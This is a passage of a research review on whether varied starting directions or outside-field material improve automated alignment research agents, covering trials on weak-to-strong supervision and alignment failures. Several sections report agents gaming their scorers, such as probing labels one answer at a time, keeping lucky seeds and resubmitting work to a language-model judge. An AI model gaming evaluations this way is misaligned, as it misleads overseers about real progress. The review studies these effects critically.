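$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

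The comparison with random material is also uncertain. Its result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 28% to 66%, so choosing the material carefully could still help or hurt considerably. When Choi and Song repeated the comparison with an added revision step, carefully chosen and random material won 15 times each. But if careful choice gave a true win rate of 55%, reliably detecting that advantage would take almost 800 problems.

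Choi and Song also didn't directly compare methods generated with random material to methods generated without material. Their evidence that random material helps comes mainly from separate novelty ratings on a five-point scale. These averaged 3.97 without material and 4.13 with either cross-domain or random material, a difference that adds up to five points over 30 problems.

The loss of coherence was larger. Ratings for whether a method was consistent and could be built as described fell from 3.63 without material to 3.33 with either cross-domain or random material. Treating the two sets of ratings as independent gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is stronger evidence than any of the novelty comparisons provide. Same-domain material also lowered coherence, to 3.47, so part of the loss may come from the difficulty of combining ideas from 21 sources. In 30 comparisons of how directly the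 methods addressed the problem, the judge preferred the no-material method 15 times and the cross-domain method 6 times, with 9 ties.

One problem asked how to adapt masked prediction, a training method in which a model fills in hidden parts of its input, to graphs and sensor data. Using material from other fields, GPT-5 combined ten seed ideas into a method that the judge considered more novel than the one produced without that material. But the judge thought the simpler method was more coherent, partly because the combined one had a robotics component with no explanation of how it fitted in. Choi and Song add that researchers already use related techniques for irregular time series, and that the judge's literature search missed these techniques.

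One result suggested that choosing the material carefully mattered. GPT-5 listed the seed ideas behind each method, and a judge checked whether the method used them. The judge found at least one unused seed idea in the lists for 8 of the 30 methods developed with random material, compared with 1 of the 30 developed with cross-domain material. The p-value is 0.016, but this was one of at least eight tests, and the usual correction of multiplying by eight gives 0.125.

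### How random and how distant the material was

The cross-domain and random sets may not have differed much. A judge rated the cross-domain seed ideas 1.73 out of 5 for relevance, or 1.91 when it could see the reworded problem. A rating of 2 means that the idea shares only a general area with the problem. Ideas found by searching with the original wording alone scored higher, at 2.16. A random draw of 21 seed ideas would usually cover six or seven of the seven areas, almost as many as PaperGym's search. PaperGym may therefore have compared two broad sets of loosely relevant ideas, which would be a poor test of whether well-chosen material helps.

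The random material was also more useful than random material would usually be, because every seed idea was a machine-learning method and every problem was a machine-learning problem. A random method from speech recognition is much easier to use in training a model than a Shakespeare sonnet is in designing a product, and in the test with product ideas, random sonnets barely changed how varied the ideas were. In a library that covered immunology, law and geology, more of the random material would be useless, so choosing the material well could matter more.

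Relevance may matter less for language models than for people. In *Relevant or Random* (2024), models wrote their own worked examples before solving reasoning problems. Random examples helped at least as much as relevant ones, and random examples from biology improved results on a set of school mathematics problems by 4%. The examples' correctness mattered more than their relevance. These problems had known answers, so the finding may not apply to research ideas.

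PaperGym's areas are also too close together to test exposure to distant fields. Researchers in speech and robotics, for example, often train similar neural networks with similar methods. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with product ideas, the two best models benefited from sources mainly when the sources were very distant from the product. An experiment on alignment could keep PaperGym's four conditions but take its material from fields outside machine learning, and it would need a few hundred problems instead of 30.

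No similar control exists for the other systems. Kargupta and colleagues did not compare Idea-Catalyst's sources with random ones. Zhao and colleagues compared random combinations with popular elements, but not with elements chosen to suit a problem.

### Different papers for different agents

Choi and Song compared single methods, so their results don't show whether outside material makes a whole set of ideas more varied. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues measured this directly in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), though only with machine-learning papers. They generated 45,000 ideas on 15 topics with ten open-weight models, giving each model either no papers or eight papers chosen by one of five search strategies.

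For the four models from 2025, ideas based on the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas generated without papers. But with four of the five strategies, pooling ideas based on ten different sets of papers gave 10.2% to 18.1% more variety than using no papers. The fifth strategy, whose sets of papers were the most alike, made almost no difference. Average novelty and quality changed little.

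These results suggest that giving a whole team of AARs the same literature survey could make their ideas more alike, and that giving each agent a different survey might have the opposite effect. Ideas also tended to vary more when the sets of papers were further apart in meaning (a correlation of 0.50, after accounting for topic and search strategy). This is encouraging for using papers from other fields, although they would be much further apart than any in the study.

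However, an agent may make little use of some of what it reads. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues removed each of the eight papers from the prompt in turn and measured how much the model's predictions for the same idea changed. They did this separately for the idea's motivation, central contribution, method and test plan. In 79% of cases, one or two papers had the most influence on all four parts.

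The order of the papers also mattered. Even after shuffling, the first paper accounted for 22% to 35% of the measured influence, depending on the model, compared with an equal share of 12.5%. An immunology paper at the end of a long list of alignment papers might therefore have little effect on an agent's ideas. Developers could put the outside material first or change the order for each agent.

The benefit for variety disappeared in newer models. Giving papers to the 2025 models increased the average distance between pooled ideas by 0.015, but giving them to the 2026 successors reduced it by 0.015, mainly because the newer models produced more varied ideas without any papers. Results from older models may therefore overstate how much variety outside material would add to a current model's ideas. However, all of these models were fairly small, with about 30 billion parameters, and stronger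 ones may behave differently.

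## Different starting directions for a team of alignment agents

Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues found that different papers made some models' ideas more varied, but they did not implement the ideas. In their April 2026 trial, Wen and colleagues had agents test their own ideas on an alignment problem. A team whose agents started from different research directions did much better than a team whose agents all had the same prompt. The directions came from within machine learning, though, so the trial is only indirect evidence about material from other fields.

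### Learning from a weaker teacher

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model (the student) learns from the labels of a weaker one (the teacher). Ideally, the student learns the task without picking up the teacher's mistakes. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that copied its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, would have a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0. More training can make the student worse, because it may eventually start to fit those mistakes.

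The teacher in the trial was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (half a billion parameters) and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base (four billion). The gap between the two was large enough to measure progress, and a training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two other tasks, judging maths solutions and judging code, served to check whether methods worked elsewhere. Each task had some test questions that resembled the training data and some that were harder or came from other sources.

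To set a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. One trained the student on all the teacher's labels, and another used only the labels the teacher was confident about. The best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23 on the chat task. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and a fully supervised student 80%, a student with this PGR would be right 64.6% of the time.

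### Nine agents for five days

The AARs were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own sandbox, which held the code for the baseline methods but no correct labels for the training or test data. They shared findings on a forum and got their PGRs from a remote scorer.

The team that started from different directions reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days, which would be an accuracy of 79.4% in the example above. The work took 800 hours of agent time, or about 89 hours per agent, and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

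The comparison with the two researchers favors the agents, because the researchers tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so they chose their methods partly by using the test data, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. One agent repeatedly trained models with different random seeds, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out some correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose.

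Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's announcement of the trial, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up. These problems cast more doubt on the 0.97 figure than on the comparison between the two teams, which presumably used the same scorer.

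### Nine directions against one prompt

The directions were deliberately vague. One agent's prompt suggested using interpretability tools and another's suggested reweighting the training data, but the agents chose their own methods and experiments. The undirected team also had nine agents, but they all started from the same prompt.

The directed team improved faster and finished with a higher score. Wen and colleagues show the undirected team's score only on a graph, but Anthropic describes it as almost triple the researchers' 0.23, which would put it a little below 0.69. So the agents did far better than the tuned baselines even without directions.

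At each step, Wen and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each team's methods were spread across eleven families. Entropy fell quickly in the undirected team as its agents crowded into a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The directed team's methods stayed spread out.

Some of the directed team's variety at the start comes from its instructions. The fact that the variety lasted is more informative, because the agents could read one another's results and were free to switch to whichever method was working best. The measure is harder to interpret late in the run because agents dropped out, which lowers its maximum from 3.17 bits for nine agents to 2.32 for five, the smallest number Wen and colleagues included.

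A simple calculation shows how much assigning directions could help. Suppose that each agent, left to itself, has a 3% chance of starting in the family that contains the best method. The chance that at least one of nine independent agents starts there is

$$1 - 0.97^9 \approx 24\%$$

If one agent's direction points to the family that contains the best method, the chance that an agent tries that family is close to 100%. But if nobody thought to include that family, the directions could lower the chance by sending agents elsewhere.

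Anthropic suggests that the volume of AARs' ideas might make up for a lack of "research taste", an intuitive sense of which ideas will work. The undirected team is evidence that volume isn't enough by itself, since it had as many agents as the directed team but they worked on ideas similar to one another's.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Wen and colleagues ran only one team in each condition. The nine agents on a team aren't independent tests, because they shared their findings and one lucky discovery could raise all their scores. The confidence bands on the entropy graph come from resampling the agents within each team, so they show how much the result depends on particular agents, not how much a second team would differ from the first.

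The gap between the teams is large, so a few repeats, at roughly $18,000 per team, would probably show whether it is real. One reason to run them is that different human directions did not raise the score in the August trial.

The directions gave the agents advice as well as variety. A researcher who suggests interpretability tools has already judged that they might work on this problem, and the undirected team didn't have that judgment to draw on. To separate the two effects, Wen and colleagues could have given the complete list of directions to all nine agents on a third team, without assigning any of them. The benefit would have come from spreading the agents out if that team had also converged on self-training and scored poorly, and from the list itself if it had done as well as the directed team.

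### Two of the methods

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. The one with the highest score, a PGR of 0.93, relies on consistency. The order of two replies doesn't affect which is better, so a model that picks a different reply when the order is swapped must be wrong at least once. The method first searches the student's internal activations, without using labels, for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones. It gives more weight to training examples where this direction and the teacher agree. After a round of ordinary training, it makes small random changes to the student and adjusts the student towards those that make its answers more confident and more consistent under swapping. It then combines the predictions of 16 students trained this way.

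The second method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how far to trust each of the teacher's labels. Let $w$ be the teacher's label for an example, $y$ the correct label, and $x$ a set of clues such as the teacher's confidence and the untrained student's own opinion. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(y \mid w, x) \propto P(w \mid y, x)\, P(y \mid x)$$

The last term is the student's prediction, and the other term on the right describes how often the teacher makes mistakes on examples like this one. Suppose the student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is right 90% of the time on such examples, that probability falls to 21%. If the teacher is right only 60% of the time, it falls only to 61%. The student trains on these probabilities, and its improved predictions then help re-estimate the teacher's error rates. The method repeats this cycle twice.

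This is close to the method epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, with the teacher as one test and the student as the other. Wen and colleagues give no indication that the agent had read any epidemiology, and a model can arrive at such a method from machine learning alone. In an experiment on outside material, researchers could therefore easily credit the material with an idea that the agents would have had anyway.

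A third method, "MDL Curriculum", takes its name from minimum description length, a principle from information theory that favours explanations that compress the data well. In practice, the method trains the student on the half of the examples about which the teacher is most confident, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. Its PGR was 0.68. A judge who read only the name and motivation might place this idea much further from the earlier methods than one who read the code.

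### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to the maths and coding tasks. They adjusted the settings for each task but did not change the methods themselves.

| Method | Maths PGR | Coding PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second-best | 0.75 | Worse than the weak teacher |

The second-best method depended heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code than for maths. Even the best method's score fell by about half on code, to 0.47, which was still twice the human baseline.

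The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data about which replies people find helpful. The score improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Both Anthropic's announcement and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describe this as a test of the agents' best method. But Wen and colleagues say the method was the one that weighs the teacher's labels against the student's predictions, which had a PGR of 0.78, so the test doesn't show how the higher-scoring methods would have done.

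Wen and colleagues blame the weak signal from the untrained model, which had only slight preferences between the replies and so could do little to correct the labels. They had prompted it for a single-letter answer and suspect that letting it reason first would have helped. They also acknowledge that, more generally, AARs tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

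A varied team might be less vulnerable to this problem, because it could offer several methods to test on a new task. The trial provides no evidence either way, because Wen and colleagues did not report how the undirected team's methods transferred.

### Lessons from developing the agents

Wen and colleagues also describe patterns they noticed while building the system. They did not test these at full scale or publish scores for them, so these observations are preliminary.

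Vague directions worked much better than specific ideas written in advance. When Claude generated a large pool of detailed ideas for the agents, many of them were again versions of self-training. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced this skew toward self-training but did not remove it. Many ideas that seemed sound also failed in practice, and agents that had committed to them wasted time they could have spent responding to early results.

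The specific ideas were both more detailed and less varied than the directions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of detail. It is still a reason to be careful about giving agents methods from other fields. An agent given a fully worked-out method based on immunology may persist with the details after they have failed. A suggestion to look at how immune systems recognise threats would leave it more room to adapt.

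Agents also did worse with a fixed workflow than without one. The workflow had them propose ideas, plan, code, run a quick check, do the full training and then analyze the results. If an idea depended on an untested assumption, they still had to plan and build the whole thing. Without a workflow, they tended to test the assumption first with a small experiment. An agent with an analogy from another field has at least one such assumption to test, namely that the two problems have the same structure.

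The team also compared an evolutionary search, which selected and modified ideas according to their scores, with agents that planned their own next steps. The search could protect variety by favouring neglected directions, but the score was its only information about how an idea had performed. If a promising method failed because its training updates grew out of control, the search might abandon the whole direction, whereas an agent that read the training logs could correct a setting and run it again. Borrowed methods probably benefit more than most from this kind of repair, as debate training did.

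### How agents share what they find

The last of these lessons concerns how agents read one another's findings. Wen and colleagues tried three methods: a database with keyword search, a remote search tool meant for more flexible queries, and a copy of all the findings in every agent's own sandbox. The local copies worked best. Even with the more flexible tool, agents mostly typed keywords, which can only find what someone already knows to look for. With local copies, they could browse and come across other findings. Wen and colleagues compare this with researchers who read widely and notice connections that a targeted literature search would miss.

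This finding comes closest of all their results to supporting the use of outside material, although the agents were browsing their own team's work. It suggests that a developer who wants agents to use papers from other fields should give them a collection to browse rather than rely on a search tool. However, *CORAL* (2026) describes a system in which agents also share notes as files that all of them can open, and warns that agents may forget to consult the files.

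Sharing has value. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), another version of the paper on the August trial, reports that removing the forum lowered the sycophancy score from 23.3% to 17.1%, though this compares only one run with the forum and one without. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) argues that a shared memory reduces repeated work if it separates general lessons from those that apply to only one line of research.

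Wen and colleagues' trial can't show whether sharing speeds up entropy collapse, because both teams had a forum. Only the undirected team's entropy collapsed, so sharing doesn't always make agents converge, but it may have reinforced that team's early preference for self-training.

### Two similar experiments outside alignment

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both assigned roles and sharing. Its agents competed in Parameter Golf, an OpenAI challenge to train the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes, within ten minutes on eight processors. The score is the number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. The agents started from a public solution that scored 1.0810.

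Ning and colleagues gave each of ten specialist agents a different part of the training process to improve, such as the architecture, the tokenizer or the way the model stores its numbers. They compared this team with ten agents that had identical prompts, ten specialists that couldn't see one another's results, and a single agent. Each set-up made 200 attempts. To measure variety, they grouped the agents' hypotheses by wording and calculated the effective number of groups from the entropy.

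| Set-up | Effective number of ideas | Improvements found | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists, shared record | 134.8 | 16 | 1.0731 |
| Ten identical prompts, shared record | 41.1 | 10 | 1.0745 |
| Single agent | 61.9 | 14 | 1.0754 |
| Ten specialists, no shared record | 121.7 | 3 | 1.0774 |

The specialists had more than three times as many distinct ideas as the agents with identical prompts, but lowered the score by only about a fifth more. Even this small advantage may not have come from variety, because the agents with identical prompts lost 59% of their attempts to the evaluation time limit, compared with 19% for the specialists.

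The specialists without a shared record had the worst result, although their ideas were nearly as varied as those of the specialists with one. They hit the time limit in 61.5% of attempts because they couldn't learn from one another's failures. Variety therefore helped little when agents couldn't build on one another's findings. The record also didn't make the specialists' ideas more alike, which suggests that a forum need not cause collapse when agents have different roles. Ning and colleagues, like Wen and colleagues, ran each of these set-ups once.

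*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) looked at who should divide up the work. Nine agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 began with no teams or directions. They discussed the problem, formed teams around different approaches and reorganised when progress stopped. On another language-model training task, also scored in bits per byte, they improved the score from 0.998 to 0.9777. Teams that the agents formed themselves but could not change reached 0.9806. Teams fixed in advance reached 0.9833, no better than agents that worked alone.

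Assigned divisions can therefore do harm if agents must follow them. Wen and colleagues' agents could leave their starting directions at any time, which may be one reason the directions helped. Gao and colleagues' results also raise the possibility that agents could spread out on their own if their instructions included a step for dividing up the work. The undirected team in the April trial had a forum, but Wen and colleagues don't describe any such step.

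### From directions to other fields

The April trial is good evidence for giving AARs different starting directions, at least on this problem, but it did not test exposure to other fields. An agent told to reweight the training data can start writing code straight away. An agent told to draw on immunology must first find a similar problem there, identify the mechanism that solves it and turn that mechanism into a training method. The agents in the trial had about 89 hours each, so they could have spent some time on this, but many of the resulting methods might still have failed.

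The vagueness of the directions is more encouraging, because a phrase such as "use interpretability tools" gives Claude almost no new information. If such brief directions kept nine agents pursuing different ideas, they probably worked by reminding Claude of things it already knew, and naming nine other fields might do the same without any papers.

A trial that gives agents the names of other fields, or papers from them, should also include a team whose agents start from different directions within machine learning. If the agents given outside fields did better than an undirected team but no better than the machine-learning team, developers could get the benefit of varied starting directions without looking beyond machine learning.

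## A later test in which broader search did not help

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published a much larger trial than the April one, and variety made no visible difference to its results. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed 1,601 methods for ten alignment failures. Scores kept rising while the range of ideas stayed the same or narrowed slightly. On the only failure where they compared starting points, teams whose agents started from five different human ideas did no better than teams that started from none.

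### How a method earned its score

For each failure, a team of five agents tried to repair one small open model with two to seven billion parameters. Three to five public benchmarks measured the failure. A method's result on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

$$c = \frac{\text{trained model's score} - \text{untrained model's score}}{1 - \text{untrained model's score}}$$

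The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%, and a method that fails to improve any one benchmark scores zero. (April's PGR measured progress towards a fully supervised model rather than a perfect score, so the two trials' figures aren't comparable.)

Using several benchmarks made it harder to succeed with a method that worked on only one. When Chen and colleagues had three teams each optimise for a single jailbreak benchmark, every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the winning methods made almost no difference on average across three others.

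The evaluator also rejected methods that damaged the model's general knowledge, school mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but this check caught only large losses. The winning methods lowered instruction-following on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. They still passed because the test was too small to detect drops of that size reliably.

The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. So the agents did useful work even though most kept to a few familiar techniques.

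### Variety over the course of a run

Averaged over the ten runs, evenness stayed near 0.5 and drifted down slightly, while the best score so far rose. Chen and colleagues conclude that how broadly the agents explore does not correlate with how well they do. But the best score so far can't fall, whatever happens to evenness, so the comparison can't show whether a more varied team would have improved faster.

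The paper's appendix reads the same curves more favourably, concluding that "the productive part of a run is its exploratory phase". Teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run, before most had settled on one mechanism.

That pattern could also appear if variety hadn't helped. Suppose a team draws 160 methods at random from a normal distribution centred on zero, the untrained model's score. The best of the first 40 would average $2.16\sigma$, and the best of all 160 would average $2.67\sigma$. The team would reach 81% of its final score in the first quarter of its draws, with no change in the variety of its methods.

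Chen and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when they studied complexity, because later methods were both more complex and higher-scoring. When they compared methods from the same stage of a run, the correlation between complexity and score weakened or reversed. They do not report a same-stage comparison for variety.

Comparing failures doesn't settle the matter. The three teams that kept exploring to the end closed 57% (privacy), 40% (hallucination) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap, while the other seven closed between 26% and 82%. The first group had a higher average (64% vs. 56%) but a lower median (57% vs. 60%), and the problems differed in difficulty.

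### Whether the favourite method was a good choice

On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same published technique. Chen and colleagues repeated the run with restrictions on what the agents could try, which gives some evidence on whether this convergence did harm.

| What the agents could use | Best score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any data they could construct | 4.5% |
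| The same, plus matching the probabilities of a frozen copy | 18.7% |
| Any technique | 26.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. The third team could also train the model to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself gives to each possible next word. The unrestricted team's winning method did this too, but first adjusted the copy's internal activations to make it less sycophantic.

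The team limited to ordinary fine-tuning on any data proposed more methods than any other team but still finished last. Trying more methods didn't make up for being confined to a poor family of them. Agents that were free to choose picked a much better family, which may be why their lack of variety did little harm on this problem.

But the restricted runs covered only techniques the agents already favoured or had considered, so they can't show whether a family of techniques that no agent thought of would have closed more than 26% of the gap. Material from another field would have to help by suggesting such a family.

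A team that converges early is not necessarily stuck with its first method. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents began with ordinary fine-tuning. Around the middle of the run, they switched to preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, once it scored higher.

### Starting from human researchers' ideas

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had published on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to describe a training method. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures.

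The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. The researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. A more relevant experiment used the human ideas as starting points. In each of 30 new runs, all five agents received the same human idea and were told to implement it faithfully, improve it, and abandon it only after a fair try. In another 30 runs on the same failures, the agents chose for themselves what to try. The two groups of runs reached similar scores.

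This comparison changed who chose the starting point, without necessarily making the team's ideas more varied. A further experiment on jailbreaks did try to increase variety. It compared three kinds of team, with seven runs of each:

- teams with no human idea
- teams whose five agents shared one human idea
- teams whose agents each had a different human idea

The average scores of the three kinds of team stayed within one another's margins of error throughout, and the teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead.

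The different ideas widened the search at first, to 1.9 bits of entropy (3.7 effective families) compared with 1.5 bits (2.8 effective families) for a shared idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, or roughly four per agent. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 effective families.

So the experiment changed variety by a fairly small amount, and only for a small part of the run. Five agents in five separate families would have had 2.32 bits of entropy. Either some of the human ideas belonged to the same family, or agents had already begun to leave them.

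The human ideas were also weak starting points for this problem. The best of the seven jailbreak ideas closed 10% of the gap, compared with 67% for the agents' winning method in the main run. An agent that starts from a method scoring 10% or less has good reason to drop it when a teammate posts something better.

With seven runs of each kind, the experiment could reliably detect only a large benefit, about 1.5 times the standard deviation between runs. It found no evidence that different human ideas helped, but it could have missed a modest benefit.

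The test is also weak evidence about outside fields, because the ideas came from specialists in the failures the agents were working on. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method shared a core mechanism, which was to train the model to give the answer it already believed when a user pressured it. A team given five ideas from immunology, auditing or linguistics would probably start further from the agents' usual methods.

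### Accepting only surprising ideas

Without a filter, the agents' typical ideas were less novel than the researchers'. Three Claude models rated each idea from 1 to 100 for how surprising it was. The human ideas averaged 42, a random sample of the agents' ideas averaged 33, and the agents' winning methods averaged 36.

Chen and colleagues then ran two teams under a novelty filter. An agent could train a model only after Claude Sonnet 5 rated the agent's idea above 60 for surprise. An agent whose idea was rejected lost a turn but could submit again without limit.

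| | Sycophancy, no filter | Sycophancy, filter | Power seeking, no filter | Power seeking, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise of the winning method | 39 | 64 | 42 | 66 |
| Share of the gap closed | 23% | 34% | 41% | 41% |
| Later audit | Safer | Only just safer than no training | Safer | Much safer |

Surprise scores were almost certain to rise, because only ideas scoring above 60 could enter the search and Sonnet 5 was also one of the three models that rated the winners. Agents may also learn to satisfy a judge without having better ideas. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026), Arcadia Impact's alignment team describes a run in which Claude agents resubmitted identical work to a language-model judge to try to get a higher score by chance. The judge's scores for the same work ranged from 3.0 to 5.75.

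The filter didn't lower the benchmark score on either problem, although earlier experiments with product ideas and machine-learning proposals suggested that more novel ideas tend to be less workable. In this test, the agents could try out and revise their ideas, and the surprising ones did at least as well as the familiar ones.

The audits were less consistent. They used Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test to look for bad behaviour. On power seeking, the filtered team's method was much safer than the ordinary one at every conversation length. On sycophancy, it was worse than the ordinary method, although it had closed 11 points more of the gap on the benchmarks. Some of that gain may have come from overfitting the benchmarks.

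In this trial, a higher benchmark score did not reliably mean a better audit result. Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different parts of the leaderboard for each of two failures, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection (following instructions hidden in the data a model is processing), the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The mid-ranked methods achieved most of the improvement in behaviour. More varied ideas could therefore raise the top score without making the model much safer, or vice versa.

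Each filtered result also comes from a single run, so the trial can't show whether the filter caused the better audit on power seeking or the worse one on sycophancy.

### Taking away the survey or the forum

In another set of runs on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the agents' working environment and compared the best scores after 150 methods.

| Internet access | Literature survey | Forum | Share of the gap closed |
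|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 29.4% |
| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |

Removing the forum, which also removed the leaderboard, cut the score by about six points. Removing the survey cut it by nearly nine, in a comparison where neither team had internet access. Taken at face value, these results suggest that agents benefit from reading and from sharing findings.

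Each row in the same table is one run, and Chen and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than the gaps in the table. It therefore seems unlikely that internet access is harmful, even though the team without it scored six points higher than the team with everything. The 11-point gain from the novelty filter on sycophancy is uncertain for the same reason.

These runs measured scores but not variety, so they don't show whether the survey or the forum made the agents' ideas more alike. The survey could make ideas more alike while still raising their average quality, which is another reason to add outside material to the survey rather than replace it.

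The survey included some work from outside alignment. One of the four helper agents covered "recent adjacent work", and the AARs could add entries. During the sycophancy run, an agent added a technique from continual learning, which studies how models can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The agent proposed using it to protect the model's general abilities, which the sycophancy training was weakening.

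The agent made this small borrowing from a neighbouring field to overcome a specific obstacle. Its situation resembles that of the contest solvers who recognised a problem they already knew how to solve. An agent given a paper from another field before it has met any obstacle has less to match the paper against.

### Why the April trial came out differently

In April, agents with different starting directions did much better than agents without them. The closest comparison in August is the jailbreak experiment, but it differed from the April trial in several ways at once.

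| | April | August, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Agents per team | 9 | 5 |
| What each agent started with | A vague direction | A detailed method |
| Shared literature survey | No | Yes |
| How long the extra variety lasted | Throughout the run | About 20 methods |
| Teams of each kind | 1 | 7 |
| Effect on the final score | Large increase | None detected |

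How long the variety lasted seems to matter most for interpreting the results. The April team kept pursuing different approaches, while the August teams quickly gave theirs up. The August result is therefore evidence that briefly widening the search doesn't help much, but it provides little evidence about teams whose agents keep working on different approaches.

How specific the starting ideas were may explain why the variety lasted in one trial and not the other. An agent told to use interpretability tools can try many methods without leaving its direction, whereas an agent given a detailed method that scores badly has to fix the method or abandon it. Wen and colleagues also found during development that vague directions worked better than specific ideas, but their specific ideas came from Claude and lacked variety, while the August ideas came from people. Neither trial gave comparable teams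 vague and specific versions of the same directions.

The shared survey is another plausible cause. It could have given the unguided August teams much of the help that the April team got from its directions. It could also have led agents given different human ideas back to the same published methods. Every team in the jailbreak experiment had the survey, so the results can't separate these effects from the effect of the starting ideas.

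Sharing results can't by itself explain why the two trials conflict, because agents in both shared their findings. It may still have sped up the loss of variety in August. In one of Arcadia Impact's runs, where agents competed on a leaderboard, an agent stopped its own work to copy a competitor's. But these are case studies, and there were no comparison runs without a leaderboard.

The problems also differed. In April, published approaches had closed only 23% of the gap, so there was little reason for every agent to follow the literature. Several of the August failures had a published technique that agents could keep improving. If the first idea agents think of is already good, sending four of five agents elsewhere wastes most of the team's time. The restricted sycophancy runs fit this explanation, but nobody has tested whether vague directions help less on the August problems.

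A stronger model might also need less guidance, because it chooses better methods to begin with or detects sooner when one is failing. In the sycophancy results, Opus 4.8 still converged, but possibly on better methods. Testing this would require running both models on the same problem with the same instructions.

Finally, the April difference could partly be luck. Each kind of team ran only once, and the August repeats suggest that scores can vary a good deal between identical teams.

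Arcadia Impact found that repeated runs tended to reach the same strategies, even when the model changed. In two runs on whether Claude has too much influence on AI safety researchers, agents independently counted Claude's contributions to the same evaluation software and used the count as their main evidence. This suggests that one run may show reasonably well which ideas agents will have, even if it predicts their scores poorly.

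Chen and colleagues repeated the jailbreak experiment seven times and drew the human ideas at random, so its result doesn't depend on a trend over time, unlike the comparison of variety and scores in the main runs. Early variety brought no large benefit for detailed human ideas on that problem. The available data can't show which of the other differences between the trials explains the conflicting results.

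Separating them would not be very expensive. A researcher could give agents either vague directions or specific ideas, with or without the survey, which makes four kinds of team. Chen and colleagues put the cost of model use at about $4 per agent per hour. Seven teams of each kind, each with five agents working for 48 hours, would cost about $27,000, plus graphics processors. Repeating the experiment on weak-to-strong supervision would show whether the result depends on the research problem.

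### The missing test of other fields

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given alignment agents material from outside machine learning and then tested the methods they produced. The nearest studies each lack an essential part of that design. Choi and Song gave a model ideas from seven areas of machine learning and compared them with random ones, but nobody ran the resulting methods.

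Kargupta and colleagues did draw on fields such as psychology. One of the six researchers who tried their system brought an interpretability problem. The problem was how to update estimates of each training example's influence when the model or its training changes. That researcher rated the system's ideas but did not test them.

One of Arcadia Impact's runs may indicate how agents treat unfamiliar material introduced partway through. The agents were writing an article for a language-model judge and had stopped making real changes. A researcher gave them a separate draft as a fresh starting point. They submitted it, saw that it scored poorly and went back to resubmitting their own. An agent that judges a borrowed method by its first score could discard it just as quickly, before adapting it to the new setting.

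Even so, a stalled run may be a good place to try outside material. Chen and colleagues also had 12 agents spend a week trying to reduce ten failures at once in a 72-billion-parameter model. The winning submission came 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 that followed was better. Introducing material from other fields at that point would put little progress at risk, and comparison with a second team that continued without it would show whether it helped.

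## What happens when novel ideas are carried out and judged

For most systems that give models material from other fields, a person or a language model rates how novel each proposal is, but nobody runs the experiment. Variety only helps a team that can tell good ideas from bad ones, and an idea that impresses a reader may fail when someone tries it. Studies of ordinary AI research show that these ratings can be misleading.

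### Ratings before and after the work

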